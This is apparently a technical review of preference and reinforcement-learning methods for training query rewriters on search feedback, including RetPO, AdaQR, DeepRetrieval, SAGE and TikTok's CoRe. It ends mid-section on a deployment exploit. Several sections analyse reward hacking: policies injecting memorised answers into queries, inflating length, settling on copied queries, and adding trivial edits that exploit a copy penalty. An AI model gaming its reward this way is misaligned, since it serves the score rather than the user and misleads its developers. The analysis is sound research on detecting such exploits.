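The conversations come from two datasets, QReCC and TopiOCQA. In both, follow-up questions often make no sense on their own, and in TopiOCQA the topic also changes partway through. GPT-4 reads the conversation so far and proposes up to 25 rewrites of the latest question. Ten of them replace pronouns and fill in missing words. For only some questions, the researchers also had GPT-4 work out what the user is trying to learn and then write ten more. The last five include an answer that GPT-4 guesses without looking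 anything up.

A retriever then searches with every rewrite and returns 100 passages. Yoon and colleagues did this with BM25 and with ANCE, a dense retriever, and kept both fixed during training. They ordered the rewrites by the rank of the gold passage. The resulting RF Collection (short for "Retrievers' Feedback") has over 410,000 rewrites from about 12,000 conversations. It leaves out more than half of QReCC's 63,501 training questions because the dataset marks no gold passage for them.

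The policy is Llama 2 7B, trained in three stages. It first learns to produce the answers in the conversations, which helps it guess answers later. It then learns to imitate up to five of the best rewrites for each question that put the gold passage in the top 30, or the single best rewrite if none do. Finally, it trains with DPO on pairs of rewrites that put the gold passage at different ranks, and the preferred rewrite must put it in the top 50.

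### A worked example

Suppose a user has been asking about ibuprofen and then types "what about for children?" The dataset marks one passage as the answer, a paragraph from an encyclopedia. Three rewrites do the following:

| | Rewrite | Rank of the gold passage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Can children take ibuprofen? | 2 |
| B | Is ibuprofen safe for children with a fever? | 9 |
| C | paediatric ibuprofen dosing | not in the top 100 |

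If a miss counts as worse than any rank, this gives three pairs: A beats B, A beats C, and B beats C. All three pairs qualify for DPO. Rewrites A and B qualify for the imitation stage, but C does not.

Now suppose C's first result is a hospital leaflet that answers the question just as well. Nobody marked it, and neither A nor B finds it. The first good passage is then at rank 1 for C, rank 2 for A and rank 9 for B, so the labels should change:

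| Pair | Winner by the gold passage | Winner if the leaflet counts |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A |
| A and C | A | C |
| B and C | B | C |

Two of the three labels are wrong, and the imitation stage has left out the best rewrite. One such question would hardly matter, but if most of the marked passages in a dataset use everyday words, the error recurs and the policy learns to avoid technical terms.

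Unmarked passages of this kind are probably common. *Adaptive Query Rewriting* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the QReCC and TopiOCQA collections contain about 50 million passages each, and RetPO's labels depend on one gold passage per question. Neither paper estimates how often a losing rewrite had retrieved an equally good passage.

The gold-passage labels in QReCC may be biased towards word-based search. With the dataset's human-written rewrites as queries, BM25 places the gold passage in the top 100 for 98.5% of questions, while ANCE does so for 81.7%. We would expect this gap if the labels originally came from a word-based search, because a passage that such a search missed would have had little chance of being labelled. The labels would then work against any rewrite whose wording departs from the human one. The test questions probably have the same bias, so a policy that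 learned it would not score lower for it.

### Results on the two datasets

These are mean reciprocal ranks, multiplied by 100, with BM25 as both the training scorer and the test retriever:

| Query sent to BM25 | QReCC | TopiOCQA |
|---|---|---|
| The question as typed | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| The whole conversation plus the question | 47.0 | – |
| Human rewrite | 39.8 | – |
| GPT-4 rewrite | – | 18.5 |
| IterCQR, an earlier trained rewriter | 46.7 | 16.5 |
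| RetPO without DPO | – | 23.4 |
| RetPO | 50.0 | 28.3 |

TopiOCQA provides the better evidence for the method. RetPO beats its own teacher, GPT-4, by 9.8 points, and DPO accounts for half of that. It also raises Recall@10 from IterCQR's 29.3% to 48.3%. (The paper's introduction attributes this gain to QReCC, but its results show that it belongs to TopiOCQA.)

A high score on QReCC is weak evidence that a policy has understood the follow-up question. Using the whole conversation as the query, with no rewriting, scores 47.0, only 3 points below RetPO. With ANCE the gap is 1.2 points, 42.8 against 44.0. Yoon and colleagues mention earlier work that found a shortcut in this dataset between the conversation and the gold passage.

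Some of RetPO's gain does not come from understanding follow-ups. The first question in a TopiOCQA conversation has no earlier context to fill in, yet RetPO's rewrites of these questions get an MRR of 32.0, compared with 14.7 for the original questions and 15.6 for GPT-4's rewrites. The policy must be adding words that help BM25 find the passage.

The policy trained on BM25's labels writes queries of 22.4 words on average, compared with 6.9 for the original questions, and about five of the words appear nowhere in the conversation. Many of those words are probably guesses at the answer. A correct guess helps BM25, since adding the correct answer to the human rewrites in QReCC raises its MRR from 40.0 to 92.4. About 60% of this policy's rewrites contain more than one sentence. With ANCE's labels, the average is 15.9 words and only 28% of rewrites have more than one sentence. The policies started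 from the same model and the same pool of GPT-4 rewrites, so the labels account for the difference in style.

I would not call this reward hacking, since the gold passage does move up. But a wrong guess in the query changes the user's question. Yoon and colleagues show a case in which the rewrite narrows the question by adding detail, and the search fails.

The RetPO paper also compares 100 of the method's rewrites with human ones, using GPT-4 as the only judge. GPT-4 saw each pair twice, with the order reversed, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. It generally chose RetPO's rewrites as clearer and more informative, and the human ones as more concise. This is weak support, because GPT-4 also wrote the rewrites that the policy had learned to imitate, and none of the three criteria was whether a rewrite kept the user's meaning. An invented detail could make a rewrite look more informative.

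### Changing the retriever

If a policy has only learned the quirks of one retriever, its advantage should shrink when another retriever runs the searches. Yoon and colleagues trained policies on BM25's labels and on ANCE's, then tested each policy with both retrievers and on both datasets. The scores are again MRR times 100:

| Training data | Test data | Test retriever | BM25 labels | ANCE labels |
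|---|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | QReCC | BM25 | 50.0 | 44.4 |
| QReCC | QReCC | ANCE | 43.3 | 44.0 |
| TopiOCQA | TopiOCQA | BM25 | 28.3 | 23.1 |
| TopiOCQA | TopiOCQA | ANCE | 32.2 | 30.0 |
| TopiOCQA | QReCC | BM25 | 44.7 | 40.1 |
| TopiOCQA | QReCC | ANCE | 42.5 | 40.9 |
| QReCC | TopiOCQA | BM25 | 18.1 | 17.2 |
| QReCC | TopiOCQA | ANCE | 23.1 | 23.2 |

On QReCC, the policy trained on BM25's labels beats the other policy by 5.6 points when BM25 runs the searches but trails it by 0.7 when ANCE does, so its whole lead is specific to BM25. It still learned something more general, because with ANCE it scores 43.3, compared with 40.4 for GPT-4's rewrites.

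On TopiOCQA, training on BM25's labels produces a better policy than training on ANCE's, even when ANCE does the retrieval. Yoon and colleagues' main ANCE result, 32.2, comes from the policy that never trained on ANCE's labels. They suggest that BM25's labels favor rewrites that include a guessed answer, and that such rewrites also help ANCE on this dataset. A policy that had only learned to exploit word counts would be unlikely to do this well with a dense retriever.

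Changing the dataset can lower scores more than changing the retriever. For BM25 searches on TopiOCQA, switching to ANCE's labels lowers the score by 5.2 points, while switching to QReCC's conversations lowers it by 10.2.

A further test used a third retriever, Contriever, with the policy that had trained on BM25's labels. Its NDCG@3, also times 100, was as follows:

| Test data | ANCE | Contriever |
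|---|---|---|
| TopiOCQA | 31.1 | 33.7 |
| QReCC | 40.4 | 45.7 |
| CAsT-19 | 44.8 | 42.8 |
| CAsT-20 | 36.9 | 41.1 |

CAsT-20 has no training set, so the researchers used the policy trained on TopiOCQA. With ANCE, it scores 36.9, above ConvGQR, an earlier trained rewriter (33.1), but below LLM4CS, which combines several GPT-3.5 outputs (45.5). Its scores are higher with Contriever, but no other rewriter was run with an unmodified Contriever, so the increase may only mean that Contriever is a better retriever than ANCE.

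These tests can expose a policy that depends on one retriever, but they all count the same marked passages as correct, so the hospital leaflet would count as a miss in every one. The retrievers may also share some errors, which is a problem for any test with a second scorer.

### Labels without a gold passage

Marked passages are expensive, and many conversations have none. AdaQR, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, uses the known answer in the conversation instead. The policy, Mistral 7B, writes three rewrites for each question, and the retriever returns five passages for each rewrite. A second copy of Mistral 7B, without the rewriting training, then computes how probable the known answer is after reading each passage. The reward for a rewrite $r$ is

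$$e(r)=\sum_{k=1}^{5}P(p_k\mid r)\,\log p(a\mid H,q,p_k)$$

where $a$ is the known answer, $H$ the conversation history, $q$ the original question and $p_k$ the $k$-th passage. The weight $P(p_k\mid r)$ comes from the retrieval scores, scaled to add up to 1. The answer model reads the original question and never the rewrite. This closes off an obvious exploit, because a rewrite that contained the answer could otherwise raise the answer's probability by itself.

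In the ibuprofen example, AdaQR could label the pairs correctly. If the leaflet makes the known answer probable, C gets a high reward even if no one marked the leaflet. But some bias toward the marked passage would remain, because the known answer often borrows that passage's wording. The overlap between answers and marked passages is greater in QReCC (an average F1 score of 0.70) than in TopiOCQA (0.39).

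A less obvious flaw is that the formula averages the logarithms of the probabilities. The paper calls the reward a marginal probability, which would average the probabilities themselves. Suppose the five passages have equal weight. One rewrite retrieves a passage that gives the answer a probability of 0.5, along with four useless ones at 0.01. Another retrieves five mediocre passages at 0.05 each. The first rewrite has the higher marginal probability, 0.108 against 0.05, but the formula scores the second higher because the average logarithms are −3.82 and −3.00. A user who needs one good passage would want the first rewrite to be preferred. The flaw matters less when the retriever gives most of the weight to its top result.

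In tests, AdaQR's labels did about as well as gold passages. Zhang and colleagues trained the same starting model both ways, with these MRR scores:

| Test data and retriever | Before DPO | Gold-passage labels | AdaQR labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC, BM25 | 45.9 | 51.9 | 52.3 |
| QReCC, ANCE | 41.2 | 45.5 | 45.3 |
| TopiOCQA, BM25 | 17.7 | 20.5 | 20.3 |
| TopiOCQA, ANCE | 33.4 | 37.5 | 38.1 |

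AdaQR can also learn from the QReCC questions that have no marked passage, and it scored higher than the gold-passage version when it used them. But the test still counts only marked passages as correct, so if AdaQR's policy finds more good passages that are unmarked, these scores won't show it.

DualReform, another method for conversational search, infers the gold passage and then labels rewrites by its rank, as RetPO does. The quality of its labels depends on how often the inferred passage is a good one. Zhang and colleagues tested a crude version of this approach, which picks the passage that shares the most words with the known answer. On QReCC this finds 82% of the gold passages, and the resulting policy does nearly as well as AdaQR's. On TopiOCQA, where people phrased the answers freely, training on these labels made the policy worse than no preference training. Its MRR fell from 17.7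 to 16.8 with BM25 and from 33.4 to 29.0 with ANCE. This does not show that DualReform fails in the same way, since a better method of inference would make fewer mistakes. But a wrongly inferred passage is worse than an unmarked good one, because training then rewards rewrites for finding the wrong passage.

Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Self-Consistent Preference Alignment for Query Rewriting in Conversational Search*, use neither a gold passage nor a known answer. They sample many rewrites of a question and favor the ones that agree with the rest. One type of label goes to the rewrite whose BM25 results overlap most with the other rewrites' results. The other two compare the rewrites' meanings and the answers a language model gives to them. To avoid rewrites that are too short, the researchers added a length bonus to the meaning score, but a policy can earn that bonus just by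 writing more.

Agreement is a reasonable proxy when most of the rewrites are good. In the ibuprofen example, however, C would probably lose again, because it finds passages that the others don't. The method still scores higher than RetPO on TopiOCQA, with an MRR of 30.6 against 28.3 using BM25. With ANCE, which wasn't used for the labelling, it reaches 41.4. The labels may not explain the whole improvement over RetPO, because the rewrites also come from a different teacher model, and at test time the policy joins three rewrites into one query, whereas RetPO writes only one.

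### What a margin filter removes

Some methods discard a pair if the two outputs score nearly the same. AdaQR keeps a pair only if the rewards differ by more than 0.1. The rewards are average logarithms, so the winner's passages must make the answer at least 11% more probable, on a geometric average. RetPO has no such filter, so it will train on a pair even if one rewrite puts the gold passage at rank 40 and the other puts it at rank 41.

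Li and Zhou (2026), in *Retrieval-Feedback-Driven Distillation and Preference Alignment for Efficient LLM-based Query Expansion*, use a margin filter for a related task. Their policy writes a short passage that answers the query instead of rewriting it, and the search system adds this passage to the query. A large model, DeepSeek-V3.1, writes two passages for each of 8,000 queries from MS MARCO. BM25 searches with each expanded query, and the passage that gives the higher NDCG@10 is labelled as preferred, provided that the gap is at least 0.01. The pairs are then used to train Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model.

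This filter removes less than it seems to. Most MS MARCO training queries have only one marked passage, so NDCG@10 can take just eleven values, one for each of the top ten ranks and zero for a miss. The smallest gap between any two is 0.012, between ranks 9 and 10, so a threshold of 0.01 discards only exact ties on these queries. The gap in NDCG@10 is also a poor measure of how close two rewrites were. Moving the marked passage from rank 3 to rank 2 adds 0.13, while moving it from rank 11 to rank 10 adds 0.29, because any rank below the top ten scores zero.

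Li and Zhou tried thresholds of 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. On the 2019 test set of TREC Deep Learning, a standard search benchmark, the policy's NDCG@10 was above 0.65 with all four and highest at 0.01. They suggest that 0.005 let in less clear preferences and that the two larger thresholds left too few pairs. But the differences could easily be noise. The test set has only 43 queries, and 0.005 and 0.01 keep exactly the same pairs for queries with one marked passage. Even the gain from DPO itself, from 0.641 to 0.654, was not statistically significant on this test set, although the gain on the 2021 set was.

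A margin filter helps when errors are random. In the earlier model, where a score is quality plus an independent error of the same size, a quarter of the labels are wrong. If the developer keeps only pairs whose scores differ by at least 2, about 8% of the remaining labels are wrong, because a random error is rarely large enough to reverse a wide gap.

By contrast, the filter can make systematic errors worse. Suppose one rewrite in each pair has a feature that adds 2 to its score and nothing to its quality, such as using the same vocabulary as the marked passages. This rewrite is actually better half of the time, but it wins 84% of the pairs without the filter and 96% of the remaining pairs with it. Its share rises because the feature itself creates wide gaps.

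The same thing happens in the ibuprofen example. Scored against the marked passage, A has an NDCG@10 of 0.63, B has 0.30 and C has 0. A threshold of 0.01 keeps all three pairs, including the two wrong ones. Raising it to 0.5 leaves only A over C, which is one of the wrong ones. Developers who want to find unmarked passages should therefore start with the pairs that have the widest margins and have people read what the losing rewrite found.

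## DeepRetrieval and SAGE: reinforcement learning on search results

RetPO scores a fixed set of rewrites once and trains on the resulting pairs, while *DeepRetrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has the policy write new queries throughout training and runs each one through the search system. The policy can therefore keep moving toward whatever earns the most reward. The experiments covered medical databases, questions about Wikipedia and standard search benchmarks. The policy learned to write remembered answers into its queries. In later experiments by other researchers, policies learned to copy the user's query unchanged. Neither habit is clearly reward hacking.

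### The reward and the training loop

The policy is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, which writes out some reasoning and then a query. For a user's question $q$ and the policy's query $q'$, the reward is

$$r(q,q')=r_{\mathrm{retrieval}}(q,q')+r_{\mathrm{format}}(q')$$

The format term rewards output in the required form, so that a program can extract the query. The retrieval term depends on the task. On the standard benchmarks it is NDCG over the top 3,000 results instead of the usual ten, because otherwise many queries would earn nothing and the policy would have little to learn from. For the other two tasks, the reward goes up in steps:

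| Reward | Medical search: share of the relevant studies in the top 3,000 | Wikipedia questions: rank of the first passage with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | at least 70% | 5 or better |
| 4.0 | at least 50% | 20 or better |
| 3.0 | at least 40% | – |
| 2.0 | – | 50 or better |
| 1.0 | at least 30% | 100 or better |
| 0.5 | at least 10% | 1,000 or better |
| 0.1 | at least 5% | 3,000 or better |
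| −3.5 | below 5% | worse than 3,000 |

The reward's largest step is at the low end of recall, where an increase from 4% to 5% adds 3.6. Raising recall from 70% to 100% adds nothing.

Jiang and colleagues trained the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method than GRPO. Each round has four steps:

1. The policy writes queries for a batch of questions.
2. The search system runs the queries, and a program computes the rewards.
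3. A second network, the critic, predicts the reward, and the program compares its prediction with the actual reward.
4. Training makes queries that beat the prediction more likely, with a cap on the size of each change, and updates the critic.

The KL coefficient is only 0.001, so the penalty does little to keep the policy close to its original way of writing. Nobody has to write example queries, but the method still needs people's judgments of which results are correct.

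### Large gains in medical search

In the medical task, each question describes the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome of a systematic review, and the correct results are the studies that the review cites. The policy writes Boolean queries for the live search engines of PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov. These are the percentages of correct studies in the top 3,000 results:

| Query | PubMed | ClinicalTrials.gov |
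|---|---|---|
| The question as given | 10.36 | 18.01 |
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 6.59 | 6.09 |
| GPT-4o | 17.59 | 16.25 |
| LEADS, the earlier best | 24.68 | 32.11 |
| DeepRetrieval | 65.07 | 63.18 |

LEADS is a larger model trained to imitate reference queries. DeepRetrieval's recall was more than twice that of LEADS on PubMed and nearly twice on ClinicalTrials.gov.

This reward is fairly hard to exploit because human reviewers chose the studies, and only a query that finds them scores well. But it doesn't penalize a query for returning irrelevant papers. If a review cites 27 studies, a query that finds 20 of them among 3,000 results earns the full 5.0, although fewer than 1% of the results are relevant. People who write systematic reviews accept long lists to avoid missing a study, but a doctor with a quick question wouldn't.

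The policy may also have learned which kinds of studies reviewers cite. For a review of the drug desmopressin in surgery, it added the condition "AND (Randomized Controlled Trial)", which was not in the question. This condition is sensible for a systematic review, but it would hide case reports from someone looking for rare side effects.

In a version trained to write queries without a reasoning step, the queries grew longer and repeated the same terms, in one case "ovarian atrophy" many times. Repeating a term in a Boolean query does not change which papers match, and the reward does not penalize length. Recall on PubMed reached 51.90%, and the researchers stopped the run early because the long outputs made training more than eight times slower.

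### Small gains with dense retrievers

DeepRetrieval helped much less with dense retrievers that had already been trained on the test domains. One of these, BGE, had been trained on the training questions of FEVER, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. The policy raised its NDCG@10 (times 100) from 82.5 to 84.1 on FEVER and from 70.0 to 70.1 on HotpotQA, and left it at 70.4 on MS MARCO. Jiang and colleagues suggest that BGE was already close to its best on these questions, and that rewording a query moves it away from the patterns BGE has learned.

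They also tried Contriever, which had not been trained on MS MARCO, on three parts of that dataset. The score rose from 31.1 to 36.1 for science and from 49.8 to 52.3 for technology, but only from 32.4 to 32.5 for health. A replication by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking On-policy Optimization for Query Augmentation*, gives the explanation mixed support. They used a version of Contriever that had been trained on MS MARCO. Its score did not improve on MS MARCO and rose 9.7 points on FEVER, as the explanation predicts, but it fell 1.4 points on SciFact, where there should also have been room for improvement.

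The gains with BM25 are larger, but some of them depend on a low starting score. These are NDCG@10 scores, times 100, for the original query and for the trained 3B policy:

| Dataset | Jiang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 14.7 → 34.0 | 32.5 → 34.3 |
| FEVER | 44.2 → 66.4 | 65.1 → 72.3 |
| SciFact | 57.3 → 64.6 | 66.5 → 66.9 |
| HotpotQA | 61.1 → 63.1 | 63.3 → 64.5 |

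On NFCorpus, a medical collection, the two trained policies score about the same, and their gains differ almost entirely because their baselines differ. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever*, also found a higher baseline there, 34.3 with BM25. Rewriting queries with their trained 7B policy raised the score to 38.1 with BM25, and from 36.8 to 37.9 with BGE. The same model without training had already reached 37.7 with BGE, so reinforcement learning added only 0.2.

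### Remembered answers in the query

For the Wikipedia questions, BM25 searches 21 million passages of 100 words each, and a passage counts as correct if it contains one of the accepted answers. A policy that remembers the answer can therefore do well by writing it into the query. Jiang and colleagues call this knowledge injection. They report it in 22.1% of DeepRetrieval's queries on Natural Questions, 41.5% on TriviaQA and 4.6% on SQuAD. (An appendix to the paper gives 33.4%, 56.9% and 10.5%, without explaining the difference.)

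Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked for the injections using the question, the policy's query and the accepted answers. It flagged any query that contained or paraphrased an answer nobody could work out from the question alone, then deleted the answer and left the rest of the query unchanged. For example, the instructions include a question about the population of New York City in 2020, where "8 million" is removed from the query but the words for population, city and year stay.

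The researchers then searched with both versions of each query. On TriviaQA, results became much worse without the injected answers, so most of the policy's gain there came from memory. Results stayed fairly good on Natural Questions and hardly changed on SQuAD. The policy had apparently learned to guess answers where guessing improved the search results. GPT-4o, which had no such training, often put answers into its SQuAD queries. Those queries found a passage with the answer in the top 20 for 64.4% of questions, compared with 71.1% for the original questions.

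The check compares queries only with the accepted answers, so if the policy remembers a wrong answer and writes it into the query, the query passes as clean. The rates above therefore count only correct guesses, and Jiang and colleagues did not measure how often the policy guessed wrong. Deleting the answer from a query also leaves in any related facts that the policy remembered, such as the name of a book's main character, so the test may understate how much memory contributed.

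### Is knowledge injection reward hacking?

Knowledge injection is defensible when the answer the policy adds to the query is correct and the passage confirms it, because the user then gets a source to check, which is the purpose of a search. People also search this way when they half remember a name. The reward discourages bad guesses to some extent, since a wrong name tends to lower the right passage's rank.

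The objection is that people mostly need search for information that wasn't in the model's training data, while benchmark questions ask about well-known facts, many of which were. A policy that relies on those memorized facts may be of little use for searching a company's internal documents or last week's news, and the benchmark score will not show this.

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, looked for this dependence in untrained models. They had seven language models write short texts about claims to be fact-checked, and added these texts to the search queries. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each text contained something that the correct evidence supported. When GPT-4o-mini had also written the texts and the retriever was BM25, it judged that they did for 75.8% of the claims in FEVER. Recall@5 was 40.5% for those claims and 23.8% for the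 others, while searching with the claims alone gave 31.0%.

This suggests that the added text helps only when the model already knows the evidence, which is roughly what Yoon and colleagues conclude. But the 31.0% is an average over all claims, and the claims the model knew nothing about may be obscure and harder to find by any method. To show that the added text hurts, we would need plain BM25's score on those claims alone.

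If the policy remembers a fact wrongly, its search could also favor passages that support the error. In one variant of DeepRetrieval, the policy searches with a short passage it writes instead of a query. In an example from Xu and colleagues, it was asked who cooks for the president of the United States and wrote that the current chef was Cristeta Comerford, which is one of the accepted answers. The search ran on a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. Once someone else has the job, searching with the same text will still favor passages about Comerford, and a language model that reads them may take them as confirmation that she is the current chef.

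DeepRetrieval's reward does little to prevent this. It depends only on the rank of the first passage that contains an accepted answer, and any rank from 1 to 5 earns the full 5.0. The reward would be the same even if the other four passages in the top five all supported a wrong answer that the policy had put in the query.

### A passage can contain the answer without supporting it

Matching an answer string is a weak test of whether a passage answers the question. For a TriviaQA question about what number Star Trek movie was called *The Wrath of Khan*, the accepted answers are "II", "2" and "two", so a passage on any topic counts as correct if it contains the word "two".

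Longer answers can fail in the same way. In one of Jiang and colleagues' own examples, the question is what another term for a pivot mounting is, and the answer is "trunnion". The first passage that counts as correct is about hydraulic cylinders and lists clevises, trunnion mounts and spherical bearings as common types of pivot mount. It doesn't give "trunnion" as another term for a pivot mounting.

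*Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) manually checked how common this is in 20 Natural Questions examples where at least one of the top three passages contained the answer. In 30% of them, the passages with the answer gave no evidence for it. Twenty examples are too few for a precise rate, but even half that rate would mean training on many false successes.

*Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) still uses string matching for evaluation. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses it in the reward for a query rewriter at the investment company Vanguard.

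Knowledge injection makes the problem worse. A policy that adds "trunnion" to its query will retrieve passages about trunnions, and each counts as correct whether or not it answers the question. The reward goes up without benefiting the user, which is reward hacking in the sense used here. To find out how often this happens, people would have to read the top passages for queries with and without the injected answer and judge whether the passages support that answer. Jiang and colleagues compared the two kinds of query only by string matching.

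### SAGE and the copied query

In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the opposite behavior. When they reran DeepRetrieval and another rewriting method with BGE as the retriever, the policies tended to settle on copying the user's query. The original queries already scored well, and even sensible rewrites often scored lower, perhaps because BGE had trained on the wording of the benchmark questions. Some prompts also told the model to keep the query if it couldn't improve it, as DeepRetrieval's own prompts do for most dense retrieval tasks.

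Wang and colleagues call the copying reward hacking, and they changed the prompt to encourage new wording. They also subtract a fixed penalty $p$ when the policy's query is identical to the original:

$$r_{\mathrm{final}}=\begin{cases}r_{\mathrm{base}}-p & \text{if } q'=q\\ r_{\mathrm{base}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They tested both changes on HotpotQA. The paper gives $p$ as 0.05 in the text and 0.02 for this test:

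| Setup | NDCG@10 | Queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows copying | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Prompt that encourages new wording | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| The same prompt with the penalty | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The new prompt accounts for the whole improvement. The penalty removed nearly all the remaining copies, but the score fell slightly. If that fall is real and comes entirely from the extra 4.7% of queries that the policy changed, those queries lost about 0.04 on average.

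The penalty is easy to get around because it applies only to exact copies. Suppose the policy writes 16 queries for one question. Fifteen are identical, and the other adds a comma that doesn't affect the results. SAGE trains with GRPO, which measures each reward against the rest of its group, so the query with the comma gets an advantage of 3.87 and each copy gets −0.26, whatever the size of $p$. Training would then strongly favor a pointless change. If all 16 queries are copies, they all lose the same amount, so every advantage is zero and the penalty has no effect. The penalty can therefore affect training only when the policy already writes some different queries, which may be why the prompt mattered more.

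SAGE also gives the policy five rewriting strategies, such as adding related terms or making an ambiguous name more specific. The policy states which one it used, and Wang and colleagues tried two ways of adjusting the reward:

- *Strategic credit shaping* ranks the strategies by their average score in the batch and divides each query's reward by its strategy's rank. A query that scores 0.5 with the best strategy keeps 0.5, while one that scores 0.9 with the third-best gets only 0.3. The better query can therefore receive the lower reward. The reward also takes the policy's word for which strategy it used.
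- *Contrastive reward shaping* subtracts a baseline, such as the median score of the batch, so that only queries above the baseline get a positive reward.

These are the NDCG@10 scores with BGE:

| Method | HotpotQA | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| Original query | 0.6633 | 0.3677 |
| GPT-4.1, no training | 0.7118 | 0.3711 |
| DeepRetrieval, rerun with Qwen3-4B | 0.6681 | 0.3676 |
| SAGE, plain NDCG reward | 0.6894 | 0.3776 |
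| SAGE, strategic credit shaping | 0.6955 | 0.3967 |
| SAGE, contrastive reward shaping | 0.6918 | 0.4035 |

The rerun of DeepRetrieval scores almost exactly the same as the original query on NFCorpus, as we would expect from a policy that mostly copies the query. SAGE does better on both datasets, with much shorter outputs. With strategic credit shaping, its outputs on HotpotQA average 66 tokens, compared with 232 for DeepRetrieval.

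The evidence for the two reward adjustments is weaker. As the formula is written, contrastive shaping subtracts the same baseline from every reward in a group. This should leave the advantages unchanged under GRPO, which already subtracts the group's average. Yet the reported score on NFCorpus is 0.026 higher with contrastive shaping than without it. The code may do something that the formula leaves out, or two runs of the same method may differ by that much. If runs vary that much, the 0.019 gain from strategic credit shaping on NFCorpus and the 0.002 loss from the copying penalty could also be due to chance.

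### When copying is the right choice

In one example that Jiang and colleagues present as a success, DeepRetrieval used the question unchanged as its search query: "Who is older, Annie Morton or Terry Richardson?" The search ranked the two relevant articles first and fourth, for an NDCG@10 of 0.88. GPT-4o rewrote the question as a list of phrases about birth dates and ages, and the search found neither article in the top ten.

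The copying that Wang and colleagues found is better described as a failure to explore than as exploiting an error in the score. A copied query gives the user the same results as without the policy, and the score measures them as accurately as before. But the policy stopped trying alternatives while better ones existed. GPT-4.1's 0.7118 on HotpotQA shows that rewriting can beat the original queries by a good margin on average. When a query already puts the right passages on top, though, copying is the correct output, and a penalty that forces a change can only do harm.

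The benchmark may also make copying look better than it would be with real users. BGE trained on HotpotQA questions, so their wording has an advantage over a real user's vague question. A policy that learned to copy on HotpotQA might copy the vague question too. Developers could check by testing on queries unlike the retriever's training data, and by counting copies separately for queries that already retrieve the right documents and queries that don't.

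## TikTok's query rewriter: an exploit found in deployment

CoRe is a query rewriter in TikTok's video search. Its engineers have retrained it every week for more than five months. During an earlier pilot, its rewrites kept getting longer while the training reward improved, and the engineers concluded that the policy was exploiting the scorer. In *CoRe*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe the exploit, the fix and the automatic checks that each week's model must now pass before it goes live.

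The system handles searches that people make just after watching a video. Someone who types "chain" after watching a bicycle repair probably wants something different from someone who types it after watching a jewelry review. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, takes the query and the last video and writes a more specific query. The training scorer is the relevance model used in TikTok's live search. It gives each query-video pair a score $s$ between 0 and 1. One third of the score comes from text and two thirds from a multimodal part.

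### A reward made of scores and clicks

There is no gold passage here. Search logs supply two sets of videos for each training example, those that people often clicked and those that people saw but usually ignored. Five random videos make a third set. For a rewrite $q'$, $S_{\mathrm{pos}}$ is the average relevance score of the clicked videos, weighted by how often people clicked each one. $S_{\mathrm{neg}}$ is the average for the ignored videos, weighted by how often people ignored them, and $S_{\mathrm{rand}}$ is the plain average for the random ones. The reward is

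$$r_{\mathrm{base}}(q')=\frac{S_{\mathrm{pos}}^{\,1.1}}{S_{\mathrm{neg}}}\cdot\left(\frac{S_{\mathrm{pos}}}{S_{\mathrm{rand}}}\right)^{0.05}$$

with limits at 0.05 and 20. If the three averages are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.03, the reward is 1.38. The exponent of 0.05 keeps the random videos from mattering much, since almost any sensible rewrite beats them.

Clicks determine which videos count toward the reward and by how much, but the policy can't control clicks. It can raise the reward only by changing the relevance model's scores, so training optimizes entirely against that model, including its errors.

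Wen and colleagues chose the live model because the search system multiplies the same score into its ranking. A rewrite that earns a high reward will therefore have the intended effect on the ranking, which a separate scorer would not guarantee. But an error in the relevance model does harm twice, first when the policy learns to exploit it and again when the same error affects the live ranking. The rewrites also create a feedback loop, because they influence which videos people see, and the clicks on those videos go into the next week's training data.

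### Pairs and weekly retraining

The policy writes 30 rewrites for each example. The method pairs each of the two highest-reward rewrites with each of the two lowest, giving four preference pairs, and keeps a pair only if the gap in reward exceeds a set margin. If the user's original query scores higher than all 30 rewrites by a second margin, the original becomes the winner in all four pairs, and the losers are rewrites chosen at random. This handles copying better than SAGE's fixed penalty because it discourages rewriting only where the scorer rates the original higher.

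Taking pairs from the extremes magnifies any consistent error, as a margin filter does. If a third of the 30 rewrites share a feature that adds one standard deviation to an otherwise normally distributed score, the top rewrite will have that feature about 80% of the time.

The loss is mostly DPO, with two smaller terms. One separately rewards a high probability for the winner and a low probability for the loser, and the other is ordinary imitation of the winner. Without these terms, the loss can keep falling while both the winner and the loser become less likely. In a test run with DPO alone, the average log-probability of the winning rewrites fell from −20 to −100 over 10,000 steps, while with the mixed loss it rose to −10.

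The first training run used about 2.4 million examples and had four phases, each with new rewrites. The rewrite earned a higher reward than the original query on 50.5% of test examples after the first phase and 58.9% after the fourth, so even by the scorer's measure, about four in ten rewrites were no improvement.

Since then, each weekly run has started from the deployed model and made one pass over the latest week's logs. The engineers test the resulting candidate on logs from the week after.

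### How the rewrites got longer

The exploit appeared in the pilot, before the five months that the paper documents. (The abstract's phrase "in production" would also fit a pilot with real users.) Average rewrite length rose from week to week, and a growing share of rewrites hit the 30-token cap, while the reward metrics kept improving. The engineers investigated and found two causes.

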